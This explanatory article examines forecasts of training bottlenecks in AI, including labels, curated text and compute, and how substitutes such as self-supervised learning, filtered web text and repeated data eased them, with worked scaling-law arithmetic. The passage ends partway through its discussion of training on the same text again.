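# Which predicted bottlenecks in AI training were overcome by substitution, and which remain

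## What a training bottleneck is and how one can give way

A training bottleneck is the input whose shortage limits how good an artificial intelligence (AI) model can get even when the other inputs are plentiful. The main inputs are data, the labels and feedback that people add to data, and computing power. Since about 2010, researchers have repeatedly predicted shortages of hand-made labels, good text, human feedback, and computing power. Some of these shortages never held the field back, because developers found a substitution, a way to get the same training result with less of the scarce input and more of another. Other shortages reappeared elsewhere, and some remain.

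How far a substitution can go depends on how training uses each input. Much of the evidence comes from language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model reads text in units called tokens, each about 0.8 of an English word, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts.

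### The stages of training and what they consume

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. A program feeds the model a passage, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the right answers, because the text already contains them. Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining. His *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) describes pretraining as building a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, of a very large body of data, and most other techniques as ways to harness what it has learned.

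The Allen Institute for AI, a research institute in Seattle, publishes its data and code along with its models, so the quantities it trains on are public. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. This was followed by 100 billion tokens weighted toward mathematics, code and question answering, then up to 100 billion more that included many long documents. People contribute to this stage by writing the text, and engineers by selecting and cleaning it.

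A pretrained model has learned to continue text. The later stages of training, together called post-training, teach it to do what a user asks. In fine-tuning on examples, developers train the model on prompts paired with good answers, using the same next-token method as in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, the answers are scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a program that checks the answer or from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer.

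In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues used both stages on GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. About 40 contractors supplied the written answers and rankings. The researchers had roughly 13,000 prompts for fine-tuning on written answers, 33,000 for ranking the model's outputs, and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, which needed no human labels because the reward model did the scoring. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger, so on this measure a modest amount of human judgment substituted for a large increase in model size.

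### What a training run costs in compute

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a run takes, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For pretraining, two numbers are enough to estimate it:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). Processing one token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working backward to calculate how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, another 4N.

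For GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, the rule gives 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. Ouyang and colleagues put the figure at 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP (one petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day). *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) counts the operations in detail for six smaller models, and each count is within about 10 percent of the rule's estimate.

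Reinforcement learning needs extra computation because the model must first generate the answers it will learn from. The compute estimate in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) assumes that the model generates several answers to each prompt and that an update then uses every token of them. For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes about 2N operations and updating on it takes about 6N. In practice, generation takes more chip time than these figures suggest, because chips run well below their peak speed when they produce text one token at a time.

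Post-training used to take very little compute. The two main runs of Ouyang and colleagues took 4.9 and 60 petaflop/s-days, under 2 percent of GPT-3's pretraining. Its share can still be small. In *EngGPT2* (2026), post-training accounts for about 4,000 of 250,000 GPU-hours (a GPU is the type of chip that does the work). But after its first release, the Olmo team continued its best reinforcement learning run for 21 days on 224 GPUs, which took about 113,000 GPU-hours, or 12 percent of what the main pretraining run had used. When developers start from a model that someone else has pretrained, reinforcement learning can take most of the compute they use. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), it took 1,697 GPU-hours, against 327 for all the project's other training stages, and generating answers took up four-fifths of each step for the smaller of the project's two models.

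### The scaling law

The standard metric for pretraining is loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 1.94 means the predictions are as uncertain as a choice among about seven equally likely tokens (e^1.94 ≈ 7, called the perplexity).

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly as parameters, data or compute increase, provided that the other two are not in short supply. If either the model or the dataset stays the same size while the other grows, the returns diminish. Hoffmann and colleagues turned this into a formula with a separate term for each. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted

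L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the predicted loss, and N and D are parameters and tokens as before. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited text. The constants A and B set how large these terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Doubling the parameters therefore cuts the parameter term by 21 percent, and doubling the text cuts the data term by 18 percent.

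Compute has no term of its own but enters through C ≈ 6ND, as a total that a developer can use for a bigger model or more text. Predictions of scarcity depend heavily on the best split between the two. Based on the 2020 results of Kaplan and colleagues, ten times the compute called for a model 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, so by about 3.2 times each. This new estimate alone raised the amount of text that developers were expected to need as compute grew.

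DeepMind tested the new split by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, using about the same compute. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio is optimal only for training loss at a fixed training budget. A developer who also has to pay for running the model will often want a smaller one trained for longer. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was trained on about 170 tokens per parameter.

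### A worked example of imperfect substitution

With Chinchilla's numbers, the formula's parameter term is 406.4/(70 billion)^0.34, or about 0.08, and its data term is 410.7/(1.4 trillion)^0.28, or about 0.16. Adding E gives a loss of 1.94.

If the model grows without limit on the same text, the parameter term goes to zero, but the data term stays at 0.16. A larger model can make up for a smaller dataset over some range, but further cuts in data require rapidly larger increases in model size, until no increase is enough.

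These constants are doubtful, however. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart and refitted the formula. The first fit was wrong because the fitting program stopped too early, which the original team confirmed, and because the original paper rounded its constants too coarsely. The new values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. They agree with the 20-to-1 ratio, whereas the old ones implied about 70 to 1. With the new values, Chinchilla's parameter term is still about 0.08, but its data term falls to 0.075, so the two are roughly equal.

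The table works out what it would take to match Chinchilla's loss with less text, under each set of constants.

| Text available | Parameters needed (2022 constants) | Compute | Parameters needed (2024 re-fit) | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 trillion tokens | 70 billion | 1× | 70 billion | 1× |
| 0.7 trillion | 345 billion | 2.5× | 170 billion | 1.2× |
| 0.35 trillion | about 150 trillion | about 550× | 1 trillion | 3.7× |
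| Point below which no model is large enough | 0.32 trillion | | 0.19 trillion | |

The entries in the third row are arithmetic extrapolations far outside the range of the experiments, not engineering estimates. The two fits differ enormously on how much of the other input is needed to make up for missing text, but they agree that some minimum amount of text is required. Substitution is imperfect here in the sense that more of one input can make up for a shortage of another only up to a point, and each further reduction requires a larger increase.

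Substitution may be harder in practice than the formula implies. Because the formula adds its terms together, a cut in data should hurt a large model no more than a small one. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* by training models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on many passes over a small dataset. They found that having less text hurt larger models more.

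Training repeatedly on the same text is a way to substitute compute for data. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model repeatedly on the same billion tokens. With a conventional setup, the gains stopped after 8 passes. Updating the model after smaller batches of text raised that to 20, and further changes to the recipe raised it to 32, so the limit depends partly on technique. But smaller batches require more sequential steps. Min extrapolates that a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion tokens of text would need over 20 years of training to get near the best stopping point, which would make time the bottleneck at that scale.

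Better technique can also change the constants, and Hoffmann and colleagues urged researchers to improve the exponents. This may now be happening. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) used OpenAI's figures for 13 of its models to show that loss on a fixed sample of the company's code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. If the constants were fixed, loss would fall more slowly over time under steady growth in model size and text, because each doubling removes less loss than the last. Either the inputs began to grow much faster or the methods got better, and we can't tell which from the loss figures alone.

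More importantly, the formula covers only pretraining, so it has no term for labels, ratings or expertise. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. One therefore cannot read the exchange rate for human judgment off a curve.

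### Dissolved, moved or persisted

A predicted bottleneck has dissolved if the input stopped limiting progress, moved if the shortage shifted to a different input or to a rarer kind of the same one, and persisted if the input still limits progress. A shortage that has moved is the easiest to miss, because models can still keep improving. If text ran short, for example, developers could keep their models improving by using the larger sizes in the table, but the shortage would move from text to compute. On the re-fitted constants, they would need about a fifth more compute with half the text, and 3.7 times as much with a quarter of it.

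The first step in choosing a verdict is to check whether the forecast was specific enough to be proved wrong. "Data will become scarce" can't be, because it gives no date or quantity. A usable forecast specifies the input, a quantity or a date, and what should go wrong. Some forecasts of AI capability have been similarly specific. In 2021, a panel of 73 forecasters predicted that the best MMLU score would reach 63.4 percent by June 2023. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent in March 2022, so the forecast was too cautious. If a prediction about an input was vaguer than that, we can still say whether the input is scarce today, but not whether the forecaster was right.

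The next test is whether capability kept rising while use of the input stayed flat. If it did, the input was not the limit. Capability has to be measured by something the input could affect, so pretraining loss can't be used to judge a shortage of human feedback. Use has to include indirect use. The 31,000 reinforcement learning prompts of Ouyang and colleagues had no human labels, but the reward model that scored the answers was trained on human rankings of answers to 33,000 other prompts. Counting only the labels in the final stage would give zero and miss those rankings.

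Last, a high unit price today is evidence that an input is still scarce, because developers don't keep paying high prices for something they can easily replace. If the old input has become cheap but a rarer version is expensive, the shortage has probably moved to the rarer version. Total spending is a weaker guide. It can soar for an input that is getting cheaper, because developers use much more of it, and it can be small for one that is still scarce. Ouyang and colleagues spent only a fraction of GPT-3's training cost on their human data and compute, yet to save money they had most comparisons labeled by only one contractor each.

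## Hand-made labels and self-supervised learning

In the 2010s, the usual way to train a model was supervised learning. People attached the right answer, or label, to every training example, and the model learned to reproduce it. A deep neural network needed tens of thousands to millions of labeled examples to perform best, and a new task usually needed a new set. Ratner, Bach and colleagues wrote in *Snorkel* (2017) that "labeling training data is increasingly the largest bottleneck in deploying machine learning systems." Labeling was most expensive when only an expert could give the answer, as with medical images. Projects also often had to relabel their data when they changed their categories partway through.

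Four years later, Yann LeCun and Ishan Misra made a broader claim in Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021): "Supervised learning is a bottleneck for building more intelligent generalist models." They argued that nobody can label everything in the world, and that some tasks, such as translating languages with few written resources, have too little labeled data.

Neither statement gives a date or a quantity, so we can't score them as forecasts. They also concern different problems. Ratner and colleagues worried about the cost of building a system for one task and sought to make labels cheaper, while LeCun and Misra worried about a limit on general ability and wanted to train without labels.

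### What it took to label ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted by what they show. Fei-Fei Li's team took its categories from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, and gathered candidate pictures with search engines. On average, only 26 percent of these candidates showed the right animal in the mammal categories, and only 4 percent did for walruses, so people had to check every picture.

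Li (2010), in *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, worked out how much labor this would take:

(40,000 categories × 10,000 pictures × 3 checks) ÷ 2 pictures per second = 600 million seconds ≈ 19 years

That figure assumes one person working nonstop; at 2,000 hours a year, the work would take 83 years. The team first tried using undergraduates, then tried having software do part of the labeling, but objected that a machine-made dataset could only be as good as the best algorithms of the time. They then turned to Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. *Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017) puts the workforce at 49,000 people from 167 countries and the collection at 15 million images.

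The labels were very useful. In the yearly competition based on ImageNet, the best entry's error rate (the share of pictures for which none of its five guesses was right) fell from 28 percent in 2010 to 3 percent in 2016. But more detailed labels took much more work. To record which of 200 kinds of object appear in each of 400,000 pictures, people would have to answer 80 million questions. The team reduced the number by asking general questions first, since a picture with no animal in it can't contain a cat.

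### Cheaper labels from noisy rules

Snorkel, which Ratner and colleagues built at Stanford, is software for weak supervision, or training on labels that are cheap but often wrong. An expert writes labeling functions, short programs that either label an example or abstain. If the task is to find sentences in medical papers that report a chemical causing a disease, one function might return "true" if the word "causes" appears between the chemical and the disease, return "false" if the disease comes first, and abstain if the word is missing. Another might look the pair up in an existing database.

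Snorkel runs every function on every unlabeled example, which produces a table full of gaps and contradictions. It then estimates each function's accuracy from how often the functions agree, without seeing any right answers. A simplified case shows how this is possible. Take three true-or-false rules that are better than chance, err independently, and are equally reliable on true and false cases. Let a₁ be the first rule's accuracy minus its error rate, and let c₁₂ be how often rules 1 and 2 agree minus how often they disagree. Then c₁₂ = a₁a₂, and likewise for the other pairs, so

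a₁² = c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃

If rules 1 and 2 agree on 74 percent of examples, rules 1 and 3 on 66 percent, and rules 2 and 3 on 62 percent, then a₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. So a₁ is 0.8, and rule 1 is right 90 percent of the time. The same calculation gives 80 percent for rule 2 and 70 percent for rule 3.

These accuracies determine how much weight each rule gets. Suppose the 90 percent rule returns "true" and the other two return "false". A majority vote would give "false", but weighting the rules gives a 49 percent chance of "true", assuming both answers are equally common. Snorkel trains a final model on these probabilities, and that model can then label examples that none of the rules cover. Real rules often make the same mistakes, so Snorkel also estimates how they depend on each other.

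On four public datasets, models trained with weak supervision came within an average of 3.6 percent of the performance of models trained on large hand-labeled sets. In a user study, experts built models 2.8 times faster than by hand labeling, and the models performed 45.5 percent better on average than those trained on seven hours of hand labeling. Weak supervision reduces the work of labeling but doesn't remove the limit that LeCun and Misra described, because an expert still has to write rules for every new task and needs one small hand-labeled set to develop them and another to test the result.

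### How to get a target without a labeler

In self-supervised learning, a program hides part of the data to serve as the label, and the model predicts the hidden part from the rest.

Pretraining uses next-token prediction, in which the model predicts each token in a text from the tokens before it, so a passage of 1,000 tokens supplies about 1,000 training examples.

Masked prediction hides words in a passage, and the model predicts them from the text on both sides. LeCun and Misra give the example "The (blank) chases the (blank) in the savanna." To fill the gaps well, a model has to learn that lions and cheetahs chase antelope there, while cats chase mice in kitchens. Several words may fit, and the model can assign each a probability because the vocabulary is finite.

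Images were harder because there is no finite list of everything that could fill a missing patch of a photograph, so a model can't give each possibility a probability. Many vision researchers therefore switched to training models to learn which items belong together, such as two differently cropped copies of the same photo, or a photo and its caption. The model converts each item into a list of numbers called an embedding, and training moves the embeddings of matching items closer together.

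This exercise has a useless solution, called collapse, in which the model gives every item the same embedding. Contrastive learning rules it out by also pushing apart the embeddings of items that don't match. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, used it to train CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. For a batch of N images with their captions, the loss for the images is

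L_image = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ]

The similarity between the embeddings of image i and caption j is sᵢⱼ, on a scale from −1 to 1. The fraction in brackets is the probability that the model gives to the right caption for image i, out of all the captions in the batch. The temperature τ, which starts at 0.07 and changes during training, sets how strongly differences in similarity affect this probability. A matching term, L_text, covers the reverse task of finding the right image for each caption, and the total loss is the average of the two. This is the same kind of loss as in next-token prediction, except that the batch provides the list of possible answers.

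A collapsed model would rate all captions as equally likely and have a loss of log N on a batch of N pairs, or 10.4 for CLIP's batches of 32,768. Suppose instead that a model gives the right caption a similarity of 0.3 and every wrong one 0.1. At the starting temperature, the right caption is about 17 times as likely as any single wrong one. In a batch of three, that gives it a probability of 90 percent and a loss of 0.11. In a batch of 32,768, its probability is about 0.05 percent and the loss is 7.5. To reach a low loss on a large batch, the model must therefore make much finer distinctions between captions.

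Radford and colleagues first trained a model to predict each image's caption word by word. A contrastive version learned to recognize ImageNet's categories about 12 times as efficiently.

### A hundred labels in place of thousands

By 2018, language researchers could measure how many labels this kind of training saved. In *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, Howard and Ruder (2018) first trained a language model to predict the next word in 28,595 Wikipedia articles, about 103 million words. They then continued this training on unlabeled text from the task at hand, such as film reviews. Finally, they added a small classifier and trained it on labeled examples, gradually unfreezing the language model's layers so that it would not forget what it had learned.

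The paper tested the model on classifying IMDb film reviews as positive or negative. With 100 labeled reviews, the pretrained model did as well as a model trained from scratch on 10 times as many. When the second step of training also used 50,000 unlabeled reviews, it matched a model trained from scratch on 10,000 labeled reviews, 100 times as many. For sorting news articles by topic, the factors were 20 without the extra unlabeled text and 50 with it. The saving therefore depends on the task and on how much unlabeled text is available, though the paper's abstract gives only the factor of 100.

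Pretraining helps less when labels are plentiful. With the full training sets, it cut the error from 10.7 to 5.7 percent on a question-sorting task with about 5,500 examples, but only from 5.5 to 5.4 percent on the news task, which had 120,000. One would expect this if the model learned much the same things from unlabeled text as from labels.

The experiment also used labels beyond the 100 it trained on. Howard and Ruder set aside a tenth of each training set to measure error, which for IMDb is 2,500 labeled reviews, or 25 times the number used for training. They used the same reviews to tune the training settings for all their tasks.

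Radford and colleagues noted that by 2021 GPT-3, a larger language model, could compete with specialized systems on many language tasks with little or no training data for those tasks.

### Recognizing images without ImageNet's labels

Vision models still depended on labeled pretraining when CLIP was developed in an attempt to copy the success of language models. Its developers trained it on 400 million images from the web and the text that accompanied them. People had already written that text for their own purposes, so the developers did not have to pay anyone to label the images.

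CLIP classifies a picture by comparing the picture's embedding with those of phrases such as "A photo of a dog", one for each category, and picking the closest. On ImageNet this gave 76.2 percent accuracy, as good as the original ResNet-50, a standard supervised network. CLIP used none of the 1.28 million labeled training images from the ImageNet competition that ResNet-50 had learned from. An earlier system that also chose categories by matching pictures with phrases had reached only 11.5 percent, even though its training started from a network already trained on ImageNet.

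On ImageNet, a simple classifier on top of CLIP's own embeddings needed 16 labeled pictures per category to do as well as CLIP did without any. The median across all the datasets in this comparison was only 5.4. On most datasets, a classifier trained on all the available labels still beat label-free CLIP by 10 to 25 percentage points. CLIP was weak at classifying satellite images and traffic signs, counting objects, and detecting tumors in lymph nodes. Replacing labels also took substantial compute, since the largest transformer version of CLIP trained for 12 days on 256 GPUs.

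Captions are still a form of human supervision. DINOv3, a 7-billion-parameter vision model from Meta, was trained without them. One copy of the network, the student, sees parts of a photo and learns to match the output of a second copy, the teacher, whose parameters are a running average of the student's. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) compares the model with the strongest models trained on captions and with ViT-22B, which was trained on billions of labeled images.

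| Test | DINOv3 (images only) | Best caption-trained model | ViT-22B (labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, accuracy | 88.4% | 89.3% | 89.5% |
| ObjectNet (deliberately hard photos), accuracy | 79.0% | 80.2% | 74.3% |
| iNaturalist 2021 (plant and animal species), accuracy | 89.8% | 87.0% | – |
| ADE20k (assigning every pixel to a category), overlap score | 55.9 | 42.7 | – |

The ViT-22B figures come from a slightly different test procedure, so small differences from that column mean little. Training without labels has roughly caught up on naming the main object in a picture. It is well ahead of training on captions on tasks that depend on where things are, probably because a caption rarely describes the location of every object. In long training runs, classification kept improving while the pixel-level results got worse, until the team added a term to the loss that keeps the similarities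 between patches of an image close to those in an earlier version of the model. In a comparison on ADE20k, this raised the score from 50.3 to 55.7.

DINOv3's results still depend partly on human work. All the scores in the table come from small classifiers that the researchers trained on human labels, on top of a network they left unchanged. The network had learned to tell things apart, but it needed labels to connect those distinctions to category names.

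People had also shaped the choice of images. The team selected part of the training data for its resemblance to existing datasets, and a tenth of the training batches consisted of ImageNet photographs without their labels. In shorter test runs, models trained on the curated mixture scored 87.2 percent on ImageNet, compared with 84.8 percent for those trained on unselected web images. The gap was much larger on iNaturalist, at 87.0 percent against 70.1. The selection of images may therefore have preserved some of the benefit of the work done by ImageNet's 49,000 workers.

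### Where people still label

Meta still needed a lot of labeling for another model, SAM 3, but automated part of it. Given a short phrase such as "yellow school bus", SAM 3 outlines every matching object in an image or video. Web captions don't contain such outlines, so Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (*SAM 3*, 2025) built what they call a data engine to produce them. One model proposes phrases for an image and another draws the outlines. Two checks then test whether each outline is good and whether any object is missing. If objects are missing, a person corrects the outlines by hand.

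At first, people did all the checking. The team then trained language models on their decisions to accept or reject, and these AI verifiers took over both checks. In a test on food and drink images, a topic neither SAM 3 nor the verifiers had been trained on, the average time per image-phrase pair fell from 50 seconds to 23.

About three-quarters of the time saved came from negative pairs, in which the object was not in the picture. These made up about 88.5 percent of the mix, and the time for each fell from 30 seconds to 6. For pairs where the object was present, it fell only from 207 seconds to 152, and these pairs take up about three-quarters of the 23 seconds that remain. The verifiers removed most of the routine checking, leaving people mainly the slow work of drawing and correcting.

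That work still improved the model. In a smaller-scale comparison, training on existing public datasets gave a score of 23.7 on the team's main test, where people score about 73. Adding data labeled by AI alone raised the score to 32.8, while instead adding the data that people had checked and corrected raised it to 45.5.

In the food and drink domain, however, data from the AI pipeline alone started slightly behind human-corrected data but caught up as the quantity grew. The model trained on it outperformed the system that had produced its labels, which ImageNet's creators had not thought possible. But this worked only when the team mixed in an equal amount of human-checked data from other domains, and the verifiers had been trained on human decisions. So a developer may not need new labels for each new topic if it already has a large stock of good ones.

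Specialist fields often lack a large stock of labeled data. To outline an organ on a medical scan, a clinician has to go through it slice by slice. Xu, Udupa and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting DINOv3-Based Self-Supervised Features for Robust Few-Shot Medical Image Segmentation*, attached a new output network to an unchanged DINOv3 and trained it to outline parts of the heart. Accuracy dropped sharply as they cut the labeled samples from 20 to 2, and it kept improving as they added more, up to 140. They suspect that the output network was the weak point, since it starts from random values and learns only from the labeled samples. Still, even 140 samples is far fewer than the more than one million that ImageNet's networks learned from. Self-supervised learning has greatly reduced the number of labels needed, but a clinician still has to make each one.

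Labels are also still used for testing. Researchers know that CLIP and DINOv3 work because they could compare the models' answers with ImageNet's labels. SAM 3's main test set has annotations from three people for every item, because people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a "large circular shape" or whether a mirror includes its frame.

### The verdict on labels

Hand-made labels no longer limit general ability in language and image recognition. Models kept improving after developers stopped labeling the data for the largest stage of training, and by 2025 labeled pretraining had nearly lost its last clear advantage in vision. LeCun and Misra were right that self-supervised learning was the remedy and that vision would follow language. Developers replaced the labels with much more raw data and the compute to learn from it.

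For precise outlines and medical images, developers need fewer labels than before, but the shortage has shifted to labels that are slower to make or require scarcer skills. Language models have also created demand for a new kind of label, people's ratings of which answer they prefer, and predicting hidden words doesn't directly supply these ratings.

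## Curated text and the forecasts that it would run out

After developers switched from labeled data to raw text, the supply of text became the next worry. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) predicted that developers would use up the stock of high-quality text before 2026 and of low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. Epoch AI, the research institute that published the forecast, later gave the date for high-quality text as 2024.

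The forecasters assumed that high-quality text was about half scraped web pages and half curated collections, such as books and scientific papers. They put the total at about 10 trillion tokens. *Will we run out of data?* (2022) reported that the largest training sets held about 2 trillion words, or 2.5 trillion tokens, and were growing by more than 50 percent a year. At 50 percent a year, they would reach 10 trillion tokens in about three and a half years.

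We can check this forecast because it specified an input, a quantity and a date. Developers passed that quantity roughly when predicted, with Meta training its 2024 model, Llama 3, on 15 trillion tokens. But models kept improving, because far more text was good enough to train on than the forecasters had counted.

### How the 2024 forecast works

In *Position*, a revision published two years later, the team expected the largest training sets to match the whole stock of public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032 (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024).

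To estimate the stock, Villalobos and colleagues started from the size of the searchable web:

raw stock = web pages × bytes of text per page ÷ bytes per token

"Will We Run Out of Data?" (2024) estimates that Google's index holds 250 billion pages. The average page in Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about 4 bytes. These central values imply about 440 trillion tokens in the index. The paper's median, from a simulation that covers the plausible range of each quantity, is 510 trillion, with a 95 percent range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

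The team then made two adjustments. They judged that developers could use between 10 and 40 percent of web text, after removing duplicates, without making models noticeably worse. And because a model can train on the same text more than once, they multiplied what was left by a factor of up to 5. Keeping 20 percent and multiplying by 3, for example, gives

510 trillion × 0.2 × 3 ≈ 300 trillion tokens

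That is about the figure Epoch AI reports, with a 90 percent range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. The figure includes repeats, so the amount of distinct text is closer to 100 trillion tokens.

The date also depends on demand, for which the paper averages two projections. One extends the historical trend, in which the largest datasets grew 2.4-fold a year and had reached about 10 trillion tokens. The other starts from expected computing power. If compute is C ≈ 6ND and developers use 20 tokens per parameter, then N = D/20 and

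D = √(20C/6)

A run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP would therefore use about 410 trillion tokens, roughly the stock that the team expected to exist by 2028. That was its median estimate for the year a run would use that many tokens.

Developers reach the limit sooner if they overtrain, which means training on more than 20 tokens per parameter to save on running costs. With five times as many tokens per parameter, the same compute uses √5, or about 2.2, times as much text, and the date moves to 2027. With 100 times as many, it uses ten times as much, and the date moves to 2025. Meta overtrained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 about 10-fold and the 8-billion-parameter version nearly 100-fold.

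Progress would not stop as soon as the full stock of text was used. Using the original scaling-law constants from Hoffmann and colleagues, Epoch AI calculated that building larger models on a fixed 300 trillion tokens could still bring gains worth about a 100-fold increase in compute before they leveled off. Paying people to write more is impractical. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. Private messages and closed social media platforms hold a lot of text, but using all of it would seriously violate users' privacy, and Villalobos and colleagues estimated that it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half.

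### Filtered web text in place of curated collections

Two discoveries account for most of the increase from 10 trillion to 300 trillion tokens. One was that well-filtered web text can be as good as curated text, which led Epoch AI to raise its estimate about fivefold.

Many researchers had doubted this. The Pile, a popular training collection, was only 18 percent web text, and the rest came from sources such as books, technical articles and conversations. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023), in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM*, trained models on web pages alone. They even removed Wikipedia and other well-known good sources, which they expected developers to add back separately. Their pipeline had five main steps:

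1. Block adult and fraudulent sites, using a list of 4.6 million domains and a score based on words in the web address.
2. Extract the main text of each page, leaving out menus, headers and advertisements.
3. Identify the language and keep only English. After this step, 48 percent of the documents remained.
4. Discard pages with too much repetition, an unusual length or too many symbols, and delete stray lines such as "3 likes". This left 23 percent.
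5. Remove near-identical documents and long passages that appear in more than one place. This left a little over a tenth.

The resulting dataset, RefinedWeb, contained 5 trillion tokens. At equal compute, models trained on it clearly outperformed models trained on The Pile and matched OpenAI's GPT-3 models on the team's tests.

Removing more duplicates does not always help. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, first removed duplicates across all 96 Common Crawl snapshots, which left 4 trillion tokens but barely improved their models. In one snapshot from 2013, the 10 percent of text that survived was worse than the 90 percent they removed. The surviving text contained more advertisements and lists of keywords, presumably because good pages tend to reappear in later snapshots while some junk appears only once. Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately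 worked better and left 20 trillion tokens. Further rules, such as dropping pages where few lines end in punctuation, reduced the final dataset to 15 trillion.

Rules like these can catch badly formatted pages but can't measure how informative a page is, so the team used the language model Llama 3 to rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The prompt focused on school-level knowledge so that the model would not simply favor technical papers. The team then trained a much smaller classifier to predict these ratings and ran it on all 15 trillion tokens, which took 6,000 GPU-hours. The pages that scored at least 3 became FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of 1.3 trillion tokens.

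In a test with 1.7-billion-parameter models, each trained on 350 billion tokens, this filter raised the MMLU score from 33 to 37 percent and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46 to 57 percent. But the model trained on text from the unfiltered 15 trillion tokens was generally better at predicting ordinary web text and social media posts.

A model's ratings can also reflect a page's style instead of its substance. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) reports how the FineWeb-Edu classifier's scores changed when researchers rewrote web pages in the style of Wikipedia. On the pages whose scores changed most, human raters following the same instructions as the Llama model gave scores 0.77 points lower on average. The researchers chose these pages because the classifier did badly on them, so the typical error is probably smaller. Still, much of the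 problem came from the Llama model's ratings rather than from the classifier trained on them.

Strict filtering also leaves less text to train on. FineWeb-Edu keeps less than a tenth of FineWeb, which is enough to train a 65-billion-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter. A developer who wants to train a larger model on text this good has to use it more than once.

### Training on the same text again

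The other discovery behind the revised forecast was that repeating training data a few times does little harm. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models of up to 9 billion parameters for *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5 percent higher than that of the same model trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

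To generalize this, they calculated how much fresh text the repeated text is worth:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. The constant R* sets how fast repeats lose their value, and the best fit was about 15. Four passes (R = 3) are then worth 3.7 times the distinct text, and 16 passes are worth 10.5 times. However many passes are made, their total value can't exceed 16 times the distinct text. Epoch AI used this result to raise its estimate of the stock by another factor of 2 to 5.

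A model that sees the same text too often begins to memorize it and gets worse at predicting new text, which is known as overfitting. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in some of their runs, including ones with 44 passes, but in their formula an extra pass never makes the model worse.

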